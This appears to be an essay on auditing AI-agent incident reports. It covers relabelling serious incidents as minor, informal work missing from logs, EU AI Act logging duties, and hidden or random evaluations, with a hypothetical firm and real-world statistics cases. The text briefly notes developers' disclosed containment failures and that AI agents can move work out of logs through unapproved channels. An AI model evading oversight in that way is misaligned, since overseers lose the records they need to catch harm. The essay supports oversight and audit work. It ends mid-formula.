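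Narrow definitions can also make comparison fairer. Companies can count deaths and dollar losses in much the same way, but they may disagree about whether a failure is "misalignment" or a software bug. Under a broad definition, companies that monitor their agents most closely tend to report the most incidents. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out has some force, since the figure of 80 came from OpenAI's own disclosures. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that silence from other developers didn't mean they had none. By mid-September, Meta and Moonshot AI had reported incidents of their own, months after the events, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

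However, comparability is a weaker argument than it seems, because incident counts can be comparable without helping to predict accidents. If the threshold is death or serious injury, every AI developer may report zero for years, and nobody could tell from those counts which company is about to have an accident.

The overload and confidentiality problems are more serious, but they mainly concern what should follow from a report. Arnold and Llerena suggest using a broad definition where the reporting duty is light and keeping the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. Companies would have to report only a few events immediately and could report the rest periodically. The law could let them combine and anonymise the reports so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. If the reports combined events too heavily, however, the agency would again be relying on the company's categories.

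For Marrowby, this might mean phoning the regulator about the one serious incident and sending a list of all 200 events every quarter, with a line on what happened in each and whether it was in a test. The regulator could then apply its own rules to the list and check whether the company had started to classify the same kinds of event differently.

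## How can relabelling be told apart from a real fall in incidents?

Suppose Marrowby now runs agents for several energy suppliers and records 200 unsafe events a quarter. In the first quarter its staff rate 40 serious and 160 minor. In the second they rate 20 serious and 180 minor, and the company announces that serious incidents have halved. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall this large. The agents may be doing less harm, or the staff may be relabelling serious events as minor.

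Serious cases fell by 20 and minor cases rose by 20, which is suspicious but could come from either relabelling or a good safeguard. Suppose an employee now has to confirm every change of address. The agent may make as many mistakes as before, but the employee catches 20 of them before a letter goes to the wrong house, so those events really are minor. An auditor can read the extra minor cases to check whether somebody caught each mistake in time.

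### Cases that bunch below a threshold

Relabelling can also leave a cluster of cases just below the threshold for being counted. Suppose Marrowby rates a wrong refund as serious if it is £500 or more, and its records show 30 wrong refunds between £480 and £499 but only one between £500 and £520. Somebody may be adjusting the amounts, or the agent may need a manager's approval to refund £500 or more, in which case the gap just means that the approval rule works.

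English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. From 2002 this target counted towards a published star rating, and chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how health inspectors looked for altered times. In unaltered records, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer. Where the records showed a sharp break at eight minutes, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number of calls between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the cases they judged significant, the recorded number fell outside the 95% prediction interval. The inspectors concluded that about a third of the services had "corrected" times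 by hand.

One service had spikes at every whole minute because its recording system was so poor that staff typed in many of the times to the nearest minute, which isn't gaming. The largest corrections would have raised a service's result by at most 6 percentage points, while results had improved by up to 20 points since 1999. So although some of the records were false, much of the improvement was real.

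Bunching can also come from real work. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that waiting times in hospital emergency departments bunched at the four-hour target, and that some hospitals brought in extra staff for the period when the government measured waiting times. The figures could be accurate and still describe an untypical period, as with the extra phone staff at Marrowby in audited months.

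It is harder to prove that somebody changed a call's category than its time. Each ambulance service decided for itself what counted as life-threatening, so almost any classification could be defended, and the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls, sometimes after the ambulance had arrived late, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

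### When outside evidence disagrees

Marrowby has much less control over insurance claims, customers' complaints and what outsiders discover than over its own ratings. If the number of incidents rated serious halves but claims stay level, relabelling may explain the fall. But claims can lag behind incidents by months, and they can rise because the company has more customers or because customers have learned that they can claim. Sorting claims by the date of the event and dividing them by the number of customers helps.

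In 2004/05, official figures showed that English hospitals saw 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly. Patients may misremember, or count from when they arrive instead of when staff register them. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients also reported an improvement, but a smaller one than the official figures showed. Bevan and Hood cite a national audit that found inappropriate changes to waiting lists at nine hospital trusts, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At five of the nine, the changes came to light only after pressure from outside. Some were deliberate, while others came from junior staff following an incorrect procedure.

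### Re-coding the minor cases

A more direct test is to have people who cannot see the original ratings rate the events in Marrowby's files again. Suppose they review a random sample of 30 of the 180 cases rated minor and rate 3 of them serious. That rate of 10% suggests 18 serious cases among the 180. Adding the 20 that staff rated serious gives a corrected count of 38, only 2 below the earlier count of 40.

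But 30 files are too few to settle the matter. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 30) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.107

The lower limit is below zero, which is impossible, so the formula isn't reliable with so few serious cases. An exact calculation that also accounts for the pile holding only 180 files gives an interval of 5 to 45 hidden serious cases. The corrected count could therefore be anywhere from 25 to 65, which means serious incidents could have fallen by more than a third or risen by more than half.

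If the coders read 90 files and found 9 serious ones, the interval would narrow to between 11 and 28, and the corrected count to between 31 and 48. They could then reject the claim that serious incidents had halved to 20, but could not say whether they had gone up or down. To distinguish 38 from 40, they would have to read nearly all 180 files, which is six times as much work as reading 30 but still manageable.

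The first quarter needs the same treatment. The figure of 40 comes entirely from Marrowby's staff, while the figure of 38 comes partly from outside coders, who may simply be stricter. Two possible results of re-coding the first quarter lead to opposite conclusions:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rated serious by staff | 40 | 20 |
| Rated minor by staff | 160 | 180 |
| Corrected count if none of the first quarter's minor cases were serious | 40 | 38 |
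| Corrected count if 10% of them were serious | 56 | 38 |

If none were serious, relabelling explains nearly the whole fall. If 10% were, the staff have always underrated some events, and serious incidents did fall by about a third. The coders should also re-rate the cases that staff called serious, since some may be minor. The best method is to remove the dates and ratings from all 400 files and shuffle them, so nobody knows which quarter an event came from.

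### How consistently people class AI incidents

Re-coding assumes that careful people would give the same event the same label. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For AI incidents, the results vary. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports an average kappa between human raters of 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots, based on only a few pairs of raters. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders who independently labelled 150 incidents involving children agreed acceptably on the type of harm, but only moderately on how the system had failed and on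 which incidents belonged among the worst cases. Deciding which cases are the worst is probably the closest of these judgements to deciding whether an incident is "serious or minor".

Clear rules seem to help raters agree on how to classify incidents. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted technical failures of an AI service into four causes. They tried a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and tightened the rules. A later check on 31 cases gave a kappa of 0.89, though the confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement, but on only 20 incidents, and one of the two raters had written the categories. Causes of technical failure may also be easier to agree on than the severity of harm.

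If two coders each rated 10% of Marrowby's 180 minor files as serious, they would disagree on 14 files with a kappa of 0.56, and on four even with a kappa of 0.89. So even a complete recount couldn't reliably distinguish 38 from 40, though it could easily distinguish 38 from 20.

A language model could do some of the coding, but the evidence is mixed. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the model's labels matched people's labels at least as well as people's labels matched each other, but there were too few comparisons to be sure. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), the average overlap between three people's labels was 0.71, while ChatGPT's overlap with them was only about 0.55. Newer models may well do better.

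Some disagreement comes from the events themselves. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. It is unclear when the incident began or ended, and whether it was one incident or one for each family.

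### Infections "present on admission"

Reading files by hand has also produced conflicting answers about how often American hospitals relabel infections. Since October 2008, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, has refused to pay for treating certain infections that patients catch in hospital. It still pays if the patient arrived with the infection, so a hospital gains when its staff record an infection as "present on admission". A review of 80 records at the University of Michigan found 18 infections that staff had wrongly recorded this way, but a national review of a few hundred records found very few.

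In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati used insurance claims from a random 5% sample of Medicare patients to compare hospitals in eight states that required detailed reports of medical harm with hospitals elsewhere. After adjusting for patients' health, they found that hospitals in the eight states reported more infections acquired in hospital and fewer present on admission.

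The innocent explanations don't fit that combination well. Sicker patients in the other states would have raised both figures there. The strictly regulated hospitals did better on most general measures of care, so they should have had fewer infections of their own. They also seemed better at spotting infections early, so they should have recorded more as "present on admission". The remaining explanation is that hospitals under weaker rules either mislabelled some of their own infections or failed to report them.

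Bastani and colleagues estimate that 18.5% of the infections these hospitals reported as present on admission, or 10,817 of 58,520 each year, began in the hospital. Urinary infections from catheters account for an estimated 9,256 of these (confidence interval 5,871 to 12,641), and bloodstream infections for 1,561 (99 to 3,023). These estimates depend on the adjustment having captured all the relevant differences between patients, which nobody can verify from claims data alone.

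They also don't show intent. Hospital coders, who turn medical notes into claims, often have no medical training and work from doctors' sparse notes. Some use software that fills in the better-paid diagnosis by default.

### Events that never reach the record

Re-coding misses events that nobody recorded. HMIC's *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014), a report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that police had put 96% of recorded crimes in the right category. An auditor who re-coded only those crimes would have found few errors. But the inspectors also checked what the public had reported, and found that police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. For violent crimes the figure was 33%. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 cases in which police had recorded a crime and later cancelled it, and found that 664 of the cancellations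 were wrong.

The downgrading that Campbell described in the 1970s was therefore rare here, and the larger problem was failing to record crimes at all. HMIC found relatively little hard evidence of dishonest manipulation and mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules, but several forces admitted that pressure to hit targets had distorted their recording in the past. Channel 4 (2014) reported that a fifth of the 8,600 officers and staff in HMIC's online survey had felt pressure within the previous six months not to record certain crimes.

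*Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), by the British rail safety body RSSB, examined injuries to people who worked on the tracks, which Network Rail owns. The law required companies to report "major" injuries, such as broken bones, and "lost-time" injuries, which kept someone from their normal work for more than three days. For every major injury, the number of lost-time injuries fell from about three in 2005 to about one by early 2010, while the number of injuries too minor to report rose from 14 to 18.

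If better protective equipment and working practices had caused the fall in Network Rail's reported accidents, as its directors believed, they would presumably have prevented a fair number of other injuries as well as two-thirds of lost-time injuries. In 2010 the company reminded staff and contractors what the law required. Over the next six reporting periods, they classed 82 of 801 minor injuries (10.2%) as reportable, compared with 32 of 835 (3.8%) in the same part of the previous year.

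RSSB estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries had gone unreported over five years, assuming that there were really 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries for every major injury. When Network Rail re-examined its old records, it found only 76. Some managers had misclassified people who came back on light duties, or had wrongly blamed an old back or knee problem. For many other injuries, the records had too little detail, and it was too late to ask the people involved.

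RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate and was done by front-line staff, managers and contractors who felt pressure or fear. It found no evidence that the directors tried to manipulate the figures, and it did not think bonuses were a significant cause. League tables and contract terms that depended on the number of injuries had helped create the fear, although Network Rail had introduced them to improve safety.

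### Making labels harder to change

Marrowby could start by writing down its categories, with rules for borderline cases, before anyone counts incidents. If it later changes a definition, it will have to re-rate the old events to publish both counts. The railway records show that re-rating works only if the files hold enough facts. For a privacy breach, the file needs to record what the agent disclosed, to whom, and what happened next, rather than just "minor privacy breach".

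Requiring detailed reports may also discourage mislabelling. Bastani and colleagues found no significant effect from having a state reporting system alone, but they did find a difference where states required details such as the patient's record number, a full description and the cause. They suggest that auditors concentrate on hospitals with an unusually high ratio of infections present on admission to infections caught in hospital. At Marrowby, auditors could use the ratio of minor to serious events in the same way. Two people could then rate each selected file independently, and a third could settle disagreements.

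None of this helps if employees are afraid to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. The best-known success is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1975. NASA runs it, removes names from the reports, and has no power over airlines. The aviation regulator mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone.

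NASA also runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers might be just as reluctant, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. They also point out that a single system rarely both collects candid reports and holds companies accountable, since people report less when a report may lead to a fine. A regulator that wants both probably needs two systems.

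Whistleblowers can reveal what a recount would miss. James Patrick, a London police officer, told Parliament in 2013 that colleagues were manipulating crime figures. According to The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog*, the UK Statistics Authority then ruled that police figures no longer met the standard for official statistics. Patrick said he was forced to resign. Allegations also need checking, as the ambulance inspectors found, so they should go to someone with access to the files.

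Outsiders also keep their own lists, such as the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers compile from public reports and which held more than 750 incidents by 2024. These databases are useful for checking whether a particular public incident appears in a company's records, but much less useful for trends, because they depend on what journalists notice and what editors count. For example, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that another database had listed smog from a data centre's gas turbines as an AI incident. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues want developers to accept reports of flaws from outside researchers and protect those researchers from legal action, which would add events that never reach the press.

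### When honest reporting looks worse

A company that does all this will probably report more incidents than before, and may look more dangerous than a competitor that doesn't. This is a serious objection to judging companies by their counts. The strictly regulated hospitals reported more infections of their own, yet 15.75% of their heart attack patients died, compared with 16.27% elsewhere. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) notes in its summary of the research that hospitals with higher reported rates may be the better ones. Larger fines for high rates would then penalise honest reporting and make mislabelling more tempting.

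A low count can even be a bad sign. RailStaff's *…a handful of rules together with the right Safety Culture* (2012) reports that Network Rail received 1,200 reports of near misses in 2011, while the oil company Shell received around 35,000 a year. Network Rail's safety director took the low number as evidence of a poor safety culture. The comparison is rough, because the companies differ in size and do different work. A long list of near misses can also come with very little harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

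Outside evidence can show whether a rise in reports means more harm. Some American states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from the duty to report, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed the loophole required companies to report more of their breaches. Yet Wei and Heim cite research in which consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in those states, perhaps because companies took more care once they could no longer stay silent.

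The energy supplier could therefore treat the first year of fuller reporting as a new baseline, and judge Marrowby on claims and injuries instead of the number of incidents it reports. It shouldn't start paying for near-miss reports, because Marrowby's staff could easily write up every typo as one. The ratio of minor to serious events is a good way to decide whose files to inspect, as long as nobody's bonus depends on it.

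## What goes missing when only the official parts of a system are logged?

Re-rating old events only works if somebody recorded them. Marrowby's log covers only the formal components, the parts named in the system's official description. An informal component is anything else that affects what happens to a customer. Marrowby has at least three. Staff paste the agent's output into a shared spreadsheet when the ticketing tool is down, they correct the agent's mistakes by hand, and some of them use a free chatbot on their own phones when the agent fails altogether.

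### Following one call through the log

Suppose a woman in flat 14B rings on a Friday evening because she smells gas:

| Time | What happens | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| 18:02 | The woman describes the smell to the agent | Yes |
| 18:03 | The agent rates the call urgent and drafts a note for staff | Yes |
| 18:04 | The ticketing tool fails, so no engineer gets a ticket | Yes, as a software error |
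| 18:05 | The agent passes its note to an employee | Yes, as an on-time handover |
| 18:09 | The employee pastes the note into the spreadsheet and corrects a wrong postcode | No |
| 18:20 | A colleague asks the chatbot to shorten the note, and the short version says "flat 14" | No |
| 18:24 | The colleague texts the short version to an engineer | No |
| 19:10 | The engineer finds nothing wrong in flat 14 and leaves | No |
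| 22:40 | The gas in flat 14B ignites and burns the woman's hands | No |

The log ends at 18:05. An auditor reading it would find that the agent recognised an urgent call within a minute and handed it over two minutes later, and the dashboard would count the call as a success. The only sign of a problem is the error at 18:04, which left a gas call without a ticket.

Unlogged work can also hide the agent's own mistakes. If staff correct 30 wrong postcodes each week before engineers set out, complaints stay low and the agent appears to get addresses right. The energy supplier might then let it run overnight without staff, and the wrong postcodes would reach the engineers.

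A log that has always left out the same things has a blind spot, but nobody is necessarily gaming it. Gaming starts when work moves out of the log. If employees learn that the auditor reads the tickets and start settling awkward cases in the spreadsheet instead, the log looks better while the service stays the same. AI agents can also move work out of the log without any help from staff, by using channels that nobody approved.

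### Work as described and work as done

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes "work-as-imagined" (what managers and rule-writers think people do) from "work-as-done" (what people actually do). The two differ because no procedure covers everything. Tools break, two urgent calls arrive at once, or a caller knows the name of the pub next door but not the postcode. People adjust, and Hollnagel argues that these adjustments are why things usually go right and sometimes go wrong.

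The spreadsheet may have got engineers to the right address on twenty earlier evenings when the ticketing tool was down. If an auditor just banned it, staff would have no backup the next time the tool failed. The auditor would do better to find out why staff needed it, then either repair the tool or make the spreadsheet an official, logged backup. The chatbot is harder to defend, because it was given a customer's details when nobody had checked what it does with them or how often it drops part of an address.

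Unofficial use of AI seems to be common. For a study published in 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Nearly half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 57% said they hid their use of it. People may well under-report something they hide from their employers. But much of this use is probably harmless, such as tidying an email, and the figures don't measure how often an unapproved chatbot affects a decision about somebody's safety.

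### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties for "high-risk" systems. The category includes systems that classify emergency calls, so it might cover an agent that decides which gas calls are urgent. Four articles matter here:

- Article 12 requires the system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.
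- Article 19 requires the provider, which is the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. The deployer must also keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", in the wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* reproduces.
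- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it goes on the market.

The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). The final text attributes the delay to late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities (Council of the EU, 2026). Articles 12, 19 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules.

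Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the Council's explanation of the delay does not mention. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are also delayed, so it probably has little practical effect before then either. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

Even once these duties apply, a company could meet Article 12 and still have no record of what happened after 18:05. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives a detailed list of what to record for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The list includes the identity of the people who checked the result. The article doesn't require these details for other high-risk systems.

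*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are therefore not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over responsibility or from poor oversight and repair. Its description of the failures is convincing, but its legal conclusion is less so. Article 12 concerns what the AI system itself can record, and a system cannot record a spreadsheet it isn't connected to. The deployer's duty to monitor under Article 26 seems a better basis for checking the spreadsheet, but that duty depends on the provider's instructions, and Marrowby's instructions would not mention a spreadsheet.

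IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but often cannot prove that it covers the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Marrowby's auditor comes once a year, so if the company kept its logs for only the six-month minimum, about half of the year's logs would be gone by the audit.

### Business messages on private phones

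American securities firms have to keep their business messages, which their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), uses in investigations. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay a $125 million penalty. For almost three years its employees had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had kept none of those messages. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), this happened across the firm, even among the senior managers responsible for enforcing the rules, and nobody hid it internally. When the SEC demanded documents, the firm often did not search employees' own devices, and some of the evidence was lost for good.

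The official archives could not have shown how many messages were missing from them. For its next round of cases, the SEC (2022) had firms collect messages from the personal devices of a sample of staff, including bankers and traders. All 16 firms had failed to keep most of these messages, and together they agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion. In January 2025, another 12 firms agreed to pay a combined $63.1 million.

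None of this proves that employees switched to their phones to hide wrongdoing. Texting is convenient, and a client may have texted first. Under new leadership, the SEC (2026) counts 95 such actions over incomplete records and $2.3 billion in penalties since the 2022 financial year, and says they identified no direct harm to investors. It also accuses the previous leadership of bringing cases to "run up numbers". If that is right, the SEC was gaming its own enforcement statistics.

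The new leadership has a reasonable point about priorities, since $2.3 billion is a lot to pay for missing texts if the texts were harmless. But the firms had not kept the messages that might have revealed harm, so the failure to identify any is weak evidence that there was none. In the JPMorgan case, the SEC said the missing records had hindered several investigations.

### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

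New York City's Local Law 144 in effect lets employers decide whether their use of a hiring tool has to be audited. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same software in the same way, and only the one that reported giving it the most weight would need an audit.

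For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers without an audit report were breaking the law. An employer without one may not use the kind of tool the law covers, may have decided that the law does not apply to it, or may have hidden an unfavourable audit. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

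The published results also look suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which a tool selects people from one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. By a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it.

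The incentives would explain that. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help a plaintiff win a much larger discrimination case. Still, *Null Compliance* cannot prove that employers withheld bad results, and one employer said it had no audit because it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York.

Enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. In addition, 75% of their test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The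 department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

*Null Compliance* suggests covering any tool that turns information about applicants into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Marrowby could similarly log anything that changes what happens to a customer's case, whether or not the official description mentions it.

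### Finding what the log leaves out

The first step is an inventory of the tools and workarounds people actually use, compiled by someone other than the system's owner. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that when state agencies were left to report on themselves, only 13 of about 100 declared AI that could "directly impact the public". The others may have had none, but the phrase is vague enough for an agency to leave out almost anything. The city also relies on its agencies' own reports. A spokesperson told City & State New York (2026) that this year's list had a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are using more AI or that they are reporting it better.

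At Marrowby, someone from outside the customer-service team could sit with staff for a few evenings and watch what they do when a tool fails. The observer would probably find the spreadsheet on the first evening that happened.

The next step is to reconcile the log with records that exist for other reasons:

| Record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model supplier's bill | Calls to the model that the log left out | Other companies' chatbots |
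| Office network records | Visits to unapproved AI websites | Phones that use mobile data |
| Staff accounts and expenses | Shared logins and paid subscriptions | Free chatbots on personal accounts |
| Engineers' job sheets | Visits without a ticket | Visits that should have happened but did not |

If the log shows 40,000 calls to the model in March and the supplier bills for 46,000, the auditor has to explain the other 6,000. Some may be automatic retries or tests. If any came from a copy of the agent that a team set up for itself, the auditor has found an informal component.

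In the gas case, the job sheet would have revealed the chatbot because it records a visit to flat 14 that has no ticket, whereas billing records would not. Auditors can look for such cases by working backwards from outcomes. Suppose they randomly sample 200 engineer visits, refunds and letters from records outside the log, and try to find every step that led to each one. If a step is missing in 50 cases, the log is incomplete for about 25% of outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 31%. They also need to sample customers' complaints and emergency reports, because a visit that never happened leaves no job sheet.

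Two separate searches can give a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose network records reveal 60 calls in which staff used an unapproved chatbot, interviews reveal 30, and 20 of the calls are on both lists. The interviews picked up a third of the calls that the network had found. If they also picked up a third of all the others, the total is

60 × 30 / 20 = 90

The two lists contain 70 different calls, so about 20 more are on neither. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a call more likely to be on the other. If an employee makes calls on a private phone and doesn't mention them in interviews, those calls will be on neither list, and the true total will be higher.

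Marrowby should then publish the share of activity that the log does not cover, next to the figures from the log. Suppose logged errors fall from 100 to 80 while coverage falls from 90% of cases to 70%. If errors are equally common in the unlogged cases, total errors have risen from about 111 (100 / 0.9) to about 114 (80 / 0.7), even though the log shows a 20% improvement. If staff tend to keep difficult cases off the log, the real trend is worse than that.

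### Privacy, storage and trust

Recording everything employees do on every device would be the most thorough check, but few people would want to work under such monitoring, and it might be illegal. According to the Council of the EU, the amended AI Act states that EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications still applies to data that companies process under the Act. A duty to keep logs therefore doesn't permit companies to read private messages. Most of the checks above don't require reading them. To find out whether staff use an unapproved chatbot, Marrowby needs the website's name and the number of visits from each team, not what anyone typed. It can reserve closer inspection for cases in which a customer was harmed.

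Text takes up little space. At 50 kilobytes a call, a million calls take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Sound recordings need far more space, but the risk of holding them is a bigger problem. A complete log would contain the addresses of people who live alone and the new address of the woman hiding from her former partner. Marrowby could restrict access, and after a set period delete the personal details but keep the sequence of events. Deleting those details makes late complaints harder to investigate, so Marrowby needs to allow for them when it chooses the period.

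Losing the trust of staff could defeat the purpose. If the employee who pasted the gas note into the spreadsheet gets a warning for it, colleagues will still need a workaround when the ticketing tool fails, and they will choose one that is harder to find. Letting staff declare their workarounds without punishment for a period would probably reveal more than network records, especially if Marrowby then gave them a tested chatbot and a backup that works. The SEC used a milder version of this approach with firms. *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (SEC, 2025) reports that in the January 2025 round PJT Partners, which had come forward on its own, paid $600,000, while the others named paid between $4 million and $12 million. The firms differ in size and conduct, so not all of the difference was a reward for honesty, but a firm deciding whether to search its employees' phones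 would certainly have noticed the smaller penalty.

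## Do randomised and hidden tests stop teaching to the test?

Marrowby's engineers prepare for the 500 listed requests because they know the release depends on them. An outside evaluator could keep the requests secret, or draw them at random from a much larger collection on the day of the test. Either would make answers harder to memorise. Whether the agent would also become safer depends on what the engineers expect to face and how much effort it would take to prepare for all of it. Sometimes announcing the test works better.

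### When to announce the test

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams to police speed checks. In a version with invented numbers, the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and they fine drivers £100 for each watched mile driven too fast. If drivers don't know which 10 miles the police are watching, each mile of speeding carries an expected fine of £10. A driver who gains £5 a mile from speeding will slow down along the whole road, but a driver who gains £15 a mile will speed on all of it. If the police announce where they are, both drivers will slow down for those 10 miles and speed for the other 90.

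Secrecy therefore works well only on people who find it easy to comply. Lazear concludes that pupils who struggle to learn need to know exactly what the test requires, while abler pupils do better with a vaguer standard. By the same logic, a small company that faces a random test on 1,000 dangers might not prepare and risk failing, but it would fix all 20 dangers on a published list. A random test is more useful for a large developer, which has the resources to prepare broadly.

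The size of the penalty matters too. If the fine were £200, the expected fine would be £20 a mile, and even the driver who gains £15 would slow down everywhere.

### Keeping the weights secret

The energy supplier could publish what its dashboard measures but hide how much each measure counts towards Marrowby's bonus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study this by extending Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of an agent with two tasks so that only the agent knows which task is easier. If the principal publishes the weights, it cannot get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. So the principal commits to choosing at random between two sets of weights after the agent has done the work.

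Suppose Marrowby has ten weeks of engineering time to divide between refunds and urgent calls. Each week spent on one will earn £3,000 and each week on the other £1,000, but Marrowby doesn't know which is which. Spending all ten weeks on refunds will earn either £30,000 or £10,000, while splitting the time equally will earn £20,000 whatever happens. The average is the same, so a company that dislikes risk will split its time unless one job is much easier, while a company that doesn't mind risk will do the easier job.

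The drawback of secret weights is that the principal has to pay the agent for bearing the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published contract is better for the principal than any secret one if the agent has no private knowledge, if it is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal has little need for balance. Secret weights are better when, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when it strongly dislikes risk and the principal can measure performance precisely. Marrowby depends heavily on one contract, so it probably fits these last conditions better than a developer with dozens of products.

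Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which part the examiners would choose.

### Drawing tasks at random

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, show that a random test can work even on a developer that doesn't mind risk, if the developer has the right expectations. In their model, an evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks, and the developer then builds an AI model to maximise its expected score. The evaluator then chooses the tasks and publishes the result. Society cares about average performance across all tasks, weighted by importance. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others.

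If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, work on anything else adds nothing to the score. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever a published list leaves something out, in some possible circumstances the top-scoring model is not the best one for society. They prove this by adding one important unlisted task that a different model handles better. At Marrowby, this task might be dealing with a refund tool that fails halfway through a payment. The theorem does not show that every published list does harm, and a list could work well if preparing for it also helped with everything else.

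Now suppose the evaluator draws one task from a secret pool. The developer's best strategy is to maximise its average performance, weighting each task by how likely it thinks that task is to be drawn. Marrowby therefore gives the refund tool some weight if it thinks the evaluator might test it, even if the evaluator has never thought of doing so. This means an evaluator who knows less than the developer can gain by revealing less about its tests.

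The loss to society from the developer's choice is at most

4B × TV

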